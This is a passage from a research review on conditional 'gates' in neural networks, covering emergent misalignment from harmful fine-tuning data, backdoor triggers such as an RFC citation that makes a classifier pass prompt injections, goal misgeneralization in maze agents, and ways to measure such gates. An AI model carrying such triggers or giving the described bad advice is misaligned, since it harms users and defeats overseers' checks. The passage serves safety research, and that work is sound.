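Researchers disagree about how well benign data protect against emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), interleaving general examples with the harmful ones was the only defense that reduced misalignment without impairing performance on the narrow task in any of the four datasets. When the general examples were carefully selected, adding as little as 5% was enough. Dubiński and colleagues see this as another case where data mixing may hide misalignment rather than remove it.

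*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studied Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that no single property of the benign data explains why it works in some studies and not in others. Much of the difference arises because the standard test questions are short. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment at both model sizes. This matters for any test of a gate, because adding a trigger to a question also makes it longer. If the harmful training prompts were long, length could become part of the trigger.

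The length of the training responses caused a similar problem in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). It largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) largely controlled for prompt length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, with one benign example for every five harmful ones. They then asked broad questions, each preceded by a sentence about the user's situation. A typical security cue mentioned changing passwords, and its matched everyday cue mentioned sorting recipe cards. Security cues led to 18.9% misaligned answers and everyday cues to 1.1%. For legal advice, the rates were 41.9% and 1.7%. In these two domains, then, misalignment depended on the cue's topic,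 not just on the presence of an extra sentence. For medical advice, the rates were 58.2% and 11.7%, so length or the mere presence of a situation may have played some part there.

Mai and Kaczér explain this by dividing a prompt into two parts, a situation and a request. In the mixed data, security situations and security requests both appear only with bad advice, so a gate on either one fits the data. To break the link between the situation and bad advice, they replaced half of the benign examples with copies of the other half, adding a situation sentence to each copy and leaving its good answer unchanged. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after a cue from the harmful domain.

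| Benign data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half replaced by exact copies | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with everyday situations | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with situations from the harmful data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The models in the last row still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of cases when the user asked for advice on the harmful topic. They had kept a gate, but a narrower one that responded to the request and mostly ignored the situation. The network must therefore have been able to learn the narrower gate, which fits the ordinary mix just as well as the wider one. When trained on that mix, however, it learned the wider gate, which also opens for the situation.

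Everyday situations closed most of the gap, even though everyday cues had hardly triggered misalignment before. Perhaps the model had learned to respond to a situation sentence and a harmful topic together, so weakening either part weakened the response. Mai and Kaczér didn't test this directly.

### How wide a gate networks learn

In Lelle's experiment, the poisoned examples all began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. These examples were consistent with gates of many widths, so the model could have learned to respond to that exact phrase, any reference to an RFC, any citation of a technical standard, or any odd opening. Lelle expected it to learn the general pattern of an authority followed by a section number, but with 50 poisoned examples it learned something else.

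| Opening of the prompt | Injections labeled benign |
|---|---|
| The training phrase | 100% |
| Other RFCs with a section number | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| Other standards with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The gate was broader than the exact phrase but narrower than technical standards in general. This is roughly what a preference for short descriptions predicts. By the earlier arithmetic, naming one token out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, while spelling out this eight-token phrase would take about 133. Recognizing "RFC" is enough to fit the data, so specifying the other tokens would add bits without improving the fit. A gate on technical standards in general would need a broader concept, which may be harder for a small model to use than a single token.

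Description length can't explain why the model learned to respond to "RFC" rather than another word in the phrase, because the Llama model that responded to "per" learned an equally short gate from the same data. Networks also don't always reduce a trigger to one token. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the model learned a combination of words, was sensitive to capital letters, and did not respond to any other category of opening. Most of the words in that trigger are common, so a gate on any one of them might have opened too often on ordinary prompts.

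The gate appeared to widen as the number of poisoned examples grew. With 20 examples, the training phrase worked on 53% of injections and other RFCs on 26%. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle interprets this as the model first nearly memorizing the phrase and then reorganizing around the more compact feature. The same figures could arise without any reorganization if other RFCs always activate the gate slightly less than the training phrase does. They would then work less often while the gate is weak and nearly as often once it is strong enough for both. The figures also come from one model at each number of examples.

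Gates that depend on meaning can also respond to a wide range of prompts. Rewording the request for tags in Saxena's experiment lowered misalignment from 21.8% to between 10.0% and 11.2%, still far above the rate without any request. A model whose trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck" misbehaved at least as often when the phrase was about a duck quacking instead.

Sometimes a network learns a broader condition than the data seem to allow. Mai and Kaczér repeated the fish-recipe experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found that 17.8% of answers were misaligned after a cue about the sea. After a cue about cooking, 25.3% were misaligned, although four fifths of the recipes in training were harmless. The harmless recipes trained the model to leave poison out of dishes without fish, but none included a good answer to an unrelated question, such as one about world leaders, in a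 conversation about cooking.

What counts as similar to the trigger seems to depend on the starting model. For inoculated models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back if it puts the network in an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity of wording predicts this less completely. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures the distance between test prompts and the training data in the model's activity *before* fine-tuning, and finds that this distance predicts how badly the fine-tuned model behaves. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly links alignment scores to the overlap between the starting model's activity on training and test prompts.

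There is a simple reason to expect this. A layer multiplies its input activity x by a matrix of weights. Plain gradient descent changes the matrix by adding terms of the form δᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the activity on training example i and δᵢ is a correction to the layer's output. On a new input x, the total change adds

Σ δᵢ (xᵢ · x)

to the output. That sum is large only if x overlaps with the activity during training. If every training prompt contained a tag, part of each xᵢ came from the tag, and removing the tag reduces the overlap. Later layers can turn a modest reduction into an abrupt change of behavior. Fine-tuning may therefore make a behavior conditional without building a separate detector, in which case the gate would add almost no complexity.

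Developers can make a gate narrower by including training examples that lack the gated behavior. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) taught models six pairs of behaviors, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. They wanted the models to keep using French but to write in capitals only when asked. When every training example included the request for capitals, capitals still leaked into answers to other prompts. The researchers then placed a clean 5% of the examples, in French but without capitals, under many different ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. Leakage fell in all six setups.

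Leakage fell less on average when the clean examples all had the same ordinary prompt than when their prompts varied, and in one setup the single prompt made it rise. With only one prompt on each side, the data also fit the reverse gate, which produces the payload *unless* the ordinary prompt is present, and some of the models may have learned that gate. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also largely confined the unwanted behavior to inputs with the correct password by including clean examples with wrong passwords. Networks can learn narrow gates, but they seem to need examples that rule out the wider ones.

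### How many levels it takes to change a goal

Reinforcement learning from scratch avoids the problem of starting with a well-behaved model. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained simulated mice to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Agents that find the cheese only in the top-left corner during training learn to go to the corner, as in the open gridworld described earlier. Seeking the corner and seeking the cheese are both unconditional goals, but seeking the corner doesn't require detecting cheese, and corner-seeking policies had the lower LLC in the gridworld.

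To measure how strong this preference is, Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a share α of levels with the cheese outside the corner to distinguish the two goals. With standard training, the agents kept going to the corner until α reached about 10%. In a second task, the cheese lay on a dish in most levels, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to make the agents follow the cheese. In a third task, with keys and chests, the threshold was again about 10%. In an earlier experiment with CoinRun, 2% was enough.

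Simplicity may explain the difference between the corner and the dish. An agent that seeks the corner can ignore objects. An agent that seeks the dish has to detect an object, just as one that seeks the cheese does, so the wrong goal has little advantage in simplicity. This explanation is only plausible, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

These shares are a useful measure of preference, but they don't convert easily into bits. The break-even calculation for gates depended on the number of examples in which the gate made a difference, not their share. If that held here, agents trained ten times as long should need only a tenth of the share. But in the dish task, training for much longer made the agents only slightly more robust. One reason may be that an agent that has already learned the wrong goal gets little useful experience from the rare levels that contradict it.

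Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such failures are possible whenever distinguishing levels are rare enough. They scale rewards so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average falls short by at most α, the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. Training may therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, making half a percent of levels distinguishing does not guarantee that training will avoid it. Like the earlier theorem about ambiguous training environments, this one does not establish which of the acceptable policies training will find.

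Between the two extremes, some agents pursued the cheese only when it was in certain places. The researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, and as α rose, the trained agent reached it in a growing share of them. Pursuing the cheese in some levels but not others looks like an environment-conditional goal, but these agents may equally have learned to recognize cheese in only part of the maze. Observing where they go when they miss the cheese would help distinguish the two explanations.

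The researchers also tried a training method that aims to minimize the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is largest, rather than maximize its average reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so an adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent changes. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

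In practice, the adversary stores levels on which the agent has done badly and replays them. In the corner task, every version of the method succeeded when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing. The strongest version also edited stored levels and had access to the highest possible score for each. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With less reliable estimates of regret, the keys-and-chests agents did worse than under standard training. When there were no distinguishing levels, the method could prevent the failure only if its edits could create some.

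## What each measure can show about goals never tested in training

In the experiments with mice and tagged prompts, the training data left the network free to learn either a gated or an ungated solution. Most of the earlier experiments did not, and this limits what their measurements can show. Take the game with forest and desert levels, in which an agent might want the coin everywhere, or the coin in forests and the exit in deserts. The training data can treat deserts in three ways:

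- The condition is rewarded. Deserts occur, and only reaching the exit earns a reward there, so an agent needs the gate to do well.
- The condition is neutral. Deserts occur, but the coin always lies at the exit, so both agents earn the same.
- The condition is unseen. Training contains no deserts.

Most experiments so far have tested rewarded conditions. Backdoor training data includes examples that only a gated network gets right, and the watermarks in the digit task helped networks predict the flipped labels. People who worry about environment-conditional goals are mostly concerned with neutral and unseen conditions, because developers rarely reward a second goal on purpose. A neutral condition might be a conversation about money in which an honest assistant and one that only wants approval would give the same answers. An unseen condition might be a date later than any in the training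 data.

A condition that is always present in training belongs with the unseen conditions, because the network is never trained without it. Examples include Saxena's models, whose prompts all contained a request for tags, and the mice that only found cheese in the corner. The gridworld networks that treated one direction differently from the rest, even though this brought no extra reward, had formed an internal branch on a neutral condition.

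For neutral conditions, two accounts of simplicity differ on the effect of more data. In the accounting that Marty and colleagues use, more data doesn't change the balance between two equally good predictors, while in the free energy formula it increasingly favors the one with the lower LLC. Counting how many networks learn the gate at each dataset size could show which account is more accurate.

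### Why training loss can miss a gate

In the MNIST digits, some corner pixels are black in every image, so a network always multiplies the weights attached to them by zero, and those weights can't affect the training loss. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that if such a weight is independent of the other weights before training, an ideal Bayesian learner's belief about it stays the same however many digits the learner sees.

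A toy network with three weights, w, a and b, outputs w on ordinary inputs and w + a × max(0, b) on inputs with the trigger. The right answer on ordinary inputs is 1, so if training contains no triggers, the loss is (w − 1)². With w = 1 and a = −2, the network outputs −1 after the trigger if b = 1 and ignores the trigger if b = −1. Both versions have the same LLC, 1/2, because the training loss depends only on w.

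Suppose that 1% of the inputs contain the trigger and that each network's own answers to them count as correct. The network that ignores the trigger keeps its LLC of 1/2, because any negative b works, whatever the value of a. The other network must also keep a × b close to −2, so its LLC rises to 1, which means the gate now adds 1/2 to the LLC.

But this is not the loss used in training. Elliott and colleagues can compare LLCs across mixes of gridworld levels because the optimal policies are the same in every mix that includes levels with the cheese in the corner and levels with it elsewhere. If the cheese is always in the corner, many more policies are optimal, because they only have to be optimal on those levels. Even one level in a million with the cheese elsewhere would rule out most of them. The half unit in the toy example is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gate's complexity,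 but training without triggers does nothing to discourage the gate.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the free energy formula to compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one. When a gated and an ungated solution have equal losses, the formula's result depends only on their LLCs. If the gated solution's LLC is higher by 3 and there are 10,000 examples, its odds relative to the ungated solution are 10,000⁻³, or 10⁻¹². If the LLCs differ only on a loss that includes triggers, they are equal on the training loss, and the odds depend on terms the formula leaves out. Even when the LLCs do differ on the training loss, an error of 1 in measuring the gap changes the estimated odds by a factor of 10,000.

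Real gates may be easier to detect than the one in the toy network. A detector runs on every input, and if its weights drift too far, the gate will open on ordinary inputs and raise the training loss. Many unseen conditions also consist of familiar parts, such as a future date that uses the same digits and month names as a past one.

An LLC measured on training data can sometimes predict behavior on unseen inputs. The evidence comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which small transformers judge whether strings of parentheses are properly nested. The training data leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts, and the two methods give different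 answers only on the omitted strings.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how each training string affects the LLC of two solutions: checking that parentheses are properly nested, and comparing the counts of opening and closing parentheses. Strings that would be properly nested without two extra closing parentheses raised the LLC of the nesting solution, so the researchers added many more of them. Some networks trained on the original data had learned to check nesting, but all 100 trained on the new mix learned to compare counts. A second mix, designed to favor nesting, raised the average score for rejecting strings omitted from training from 31% to 50%. However, it did so by lowering the LLC of the nesting solution, rather than by raising that of the counting solution as planned.

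Nesting and counting require different computations on every training string, which is why the training loss could reflect the difference. A gate that does almost nothing until its trigger appears would affect the loss much less.

### Examples, compression and forgetting

Prequential code length also cannot distinguish a gated network from an ungated one when training never triggers the gate, because both predict the training answers equally well. If triggered examples are added, it measures how hard the gate is to teach, but even a gate that is easy to teach might rarely form without teaching.

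Compression can measure how many bits an idle gate takes up if the experimenter knows the trigger and checks the triggered inputs separately. This describes a gate that already exists, but doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

Forgetting bears more directly on this question because it shows how training without triggers affects an existing gate. In the toy network, such training leaves a and b unchanged unless there is weight decay. Experiments with Qwen models suggest that it changes real networks more readily. The prompts told a model to do one thing if a flag was 0 and another if it was 1, and the model obeyed. The experimenters then fine-tuned it on another model's answers, always with the flag at 0. Afterward, the model usually behaved as if the flag were 0 even when it was 1, although no training example had penalized the behavior for 1.

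This is what one would expect if training tends to remove conditions that it doesn't reward. But the effect didn't appear in every experiment. Models trained to answer in English when a tag specified English kept answering in English when the tag specified Spanish, but training in Spanish instead had no such effect. When the tag varied among English, French and German in training, the model still answered in Spanish when the tag specified it. Perhaps a network that needs a detector for some tag values gains little by ignoring the others. The experimenters considered this and several other explanations, but none accounted for all the results.

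### Counting conditional networks

The theory suggests a quantity that bears more directly on the question. Among all the weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, some share must behave conditionally on probe inputs, which contain the unseen condition and play no part in training:

share = volume of low-loss settings that behave conditionally on the probes ÷ volume of all low-loss settings

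This measure is inferred from the theory and is not established. It includes the constant factors that the LLC leaves out, and it counts every way of implementing a gate. A more practical version is to train many networks independently and count how many behave conditionally.

Li and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained 270 networks on the parentheses task, varying the depth, weight decay and random seeds, and every network correctly classified at least 99% of validation strings like those in training. On the omitted strings, one group of networks mostly checked nesting, another compared counts, and a third, smaller group answered according to the first symbol alone. This third group must have used a different rule on ordinary strings, even though nobody had planted a trigger, because the first-symbol rule misclassifies half of the malformed ones.

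All the first-symbol networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every single-layer network compared counts. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the network learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string that kept appearing in training. If so, a conditional behavior can arise because training fails to remove an old rule, even without pressure to build a gate.

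The two versions of the share can differ greatly. Suppose a and b in the toy network start as random draws from a standard bell curve. Half of all low-loss settings then have a positive b, so they react to the trigger in some way, but only about 0.4% produce an output within 0.1 of −1. Training without weight decay never changes a or b, so trained networks have the same proportions. With enough weight decay, both weights shrink toward zero and the reaction disappears. Izmailov and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a real image classifier. Averaging over weight settings drawn in proportion to their probability was more accurate than ordinary training on clean images, but less accurate on heavily pixelated ones (44% compared with 69%).

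The volumes are also extremely hard to estimate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and measures how far one can move in random directions before its behavior changes by a set amount. The estimated volume depends on each distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With a million weights, a direction in which one can go 1% further counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a simple random sample misses them, so its estimate is too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

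Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often. They also weight the settings by the distribution that training starts from, because weights attached to unused pixels would otherwise make the volume infinite. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing it at random is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The true value is unknown, and an error of one part in a million in that exponent would change the estimate by 360 orders of magnitude, far more than a gate is likely to add.

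Their method may still be useful for comparing similar networks. An image classifier they trained to fail on a separate set of images ended up with a smaller estimated volume than a normal one, even on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. But earlier in training the sabotaged network had the larger volume, so a single comparison could be misleading. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise finds that adding mislabeled examples equal to about 3% of the training set makes the low-loss region noticeably smaller. Training rewarded the bad behavior in both cases, so these results show that networks with learned exceptions occupy a smaller volume of weight space, but they don't show how often such exceptions arise when training doesn't reward them.

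Training many networks avoids the need to estimate volumes, but even if none of 300 networks were conditional, that would only suggest that the true share is below about 1%. This is a weak guarantee for developers who will train their system only once. A fixed set of probes can also miss gates, because a probe for one token doesn't detect gates on others. Experimenters therefore need many probes, or a way to find triggers from the weights.

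The table compares what the measures can show in each situation.

| Measure | Rewarded condition | Neutral condition | Unseen condition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, or code length | How much data it takes to teach the gate | Little, since both solutions predict equally well | Nothing, unless triggered examples are added | A detailed curve requires training many networks |
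| LLC | How precisely the gate's weights must be set | Extra precision, if the gate affects training loss | Misses weights that only matter on unseen inputs | Noise and sampler settings |
| Compressibility | How many bits the gate takes up | The same, if probes check the gate | The same, if the trigger is known | Depends on the compressor |
| Forgetting rate | How many opposing examples remove the gate | Whether an unrewarded gate fades | Whether training without triggers erodes the gate | Depends on later data and the optimizer |
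| Share of conditional networks | Nearly all, if training succeeds | How often training builds an unrewarded gate | The same | Rare gates and unknown triggers |

### A paired experiment

An experiment could relate a gate's measured simplicity cost to the chance that training produces the gate. One part would measure the cost, and the other would test what networks learn when they don't need the gate.

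The first part would train four kinds of model on the same questions for the same number of steps. The payload could be a short remark about whales after an otherwise normal answer, which would leave the main task intact.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| No payload | Normal answers throughout | One extra word, only after the trigger |
| Payload | The remark after every answer | The remark, only after the trigger |

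The extra word makes detecting the trigger useful to the model while adding almost nothing to learn. Every model would also see a sham trigger, a second phrase that is as common as the real one but predicts nothing. If the sham trigger also produced the remark, the gate would be responding to unusual phrases in general.

Subtracting the simplicity cost without the gate from the one with the gate in each row gives two estimates of what the gate adds. If they differ greatly, the amount the gate adds depends on the payload, and we would learn little about goals from a figure for whale remarks.

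All four measures should come from the same models. The experimenters would record code length during training, then copy each finished model for the other three measures, since compression and further training damage the model. They would estimate the LLC with and without triggered inputs. In the forgetting test, they would count the examples that oppose the payload as well as the training steps. They may have to estimate the LLC for only some of the models, because the process is slow. Wang and Murfet took 5,000 samples from each of four sampling runs per network, and had to keep the steps very small to keep the sampler stable.

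The first part would measure how much complexity a gate on each feature adds. In the second part, every training prompt would have the same feature and every answer would include the remark, so training would not reward a gate. The networks would then be tested on probes without the feature. The shared feature could be an obvious phrase for some networks and something harder to detect for others, such as an even number of words, so that the complexity added by a gate varies. Probes should match the training prompts in length and topic.

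Both parts need networks trained from scratch as well as pretrained ones. The networks trained from scratch, which are small enough to train by the hundred, test the claim that simplicity works against gates from the start. The pretrained networks test fine-tuning, where the model already has useful detectors and normal answers to fall back on. Changing the seed when fine-tuning one pretrained model changes little besides the order of the data, so using several starting models would be better than doing many runs from one.

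If a bias toward simplicity disfavors gates, conditional networks should become rarer as the gate's measured complexity rises, and the measure that best predicts this decline would be the most useful of the four. If each added bit halves the odds, a gate that adds 8 bits should appear in about 4 of 1,000 networks. A gate that adds 20 bits would probably never appear, so the experiment can only test this relationship for gates that add fairly few bits.

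A gate that adds much complexity in fresh networks but almost none in pretrained ones would support the view that capable models can add conditions by connecting concepts they already have. Simplicity would then offer little protection against conditional behaviors during fine-tuning. If conditional networks are equally common regardless of how much complexity the gate adds, some other factor must determine whether they form, such as how far the weights have to move from where they started or which rules are left over from earlier training. If the four measures rank the gates differently, there may be no single simplicity cost.

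### A second goal or a triggered habit

Even a clear result from this experiment would be evidence about remarks rather than goals. A habit consists of particular responses, whereas a goal leads to whatever actions serve it, including ones the agent has never taken under the same condition. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change which actions are needed to achieve the goal.

Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the exit in deserts and has used rafts to reach coins in forests. An experimenter could put a river in front of the exit in a desert level. If the agent takes a raft to the exit, it probably has a goal of reaching the exit in deserts. If it walks up to the water and stops, it may only have a habit of walking toward exits, though it may also have failed to realize that rafts work in deserts. To check for this, the experimenter could reward the agent for some unrelated use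 of rafts in deserts before repeating the test. Placing a coin across the river in another desert level wouldn't settle the question, because the agent may not want coins there.

Further training offers another test. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes asking in which contexts a value is active and how reinforcing a goal in one situation affects its pursuit in another. In the desert example, one could penalize the agent for taking a raft to the exit and see whether it also stops digging tunnels to exits in other desert levels. If both behaviors fade together, they probably serve one goal, but if only the rafting fades, they are more likely to be separate habits. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent hasn't just become worse at everything in deserts.

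Language models show some transfer of this kind. After training on poisoned fish recipes, the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues tested sometimes gave misaligned answers when asked which historical figures it would invite to a seafood dinner. The recipes contained nothing like these answers, and the model gave none when the question didn't mention seafood. The researchers suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", broad characters that appear only with certain cues. The behavior goes beyond adding poison to recipes, but the rate of misaligned answers was only 1.4%, and a single misaligned answer doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal.

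In another of their results, misalignment after a coding cue, averaged over all questions, rose with the share of insecure code in training. But for a question about what the model would wish for, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. This difference held across six training runs for each of the main mixes, and it is hard to reconcile with a cue that simply switches on one stable character. A conditional goal should be more consistent, leading to choices that serve the same end across many different tasks, even when each task requires several steps and the direct route doesn't work.
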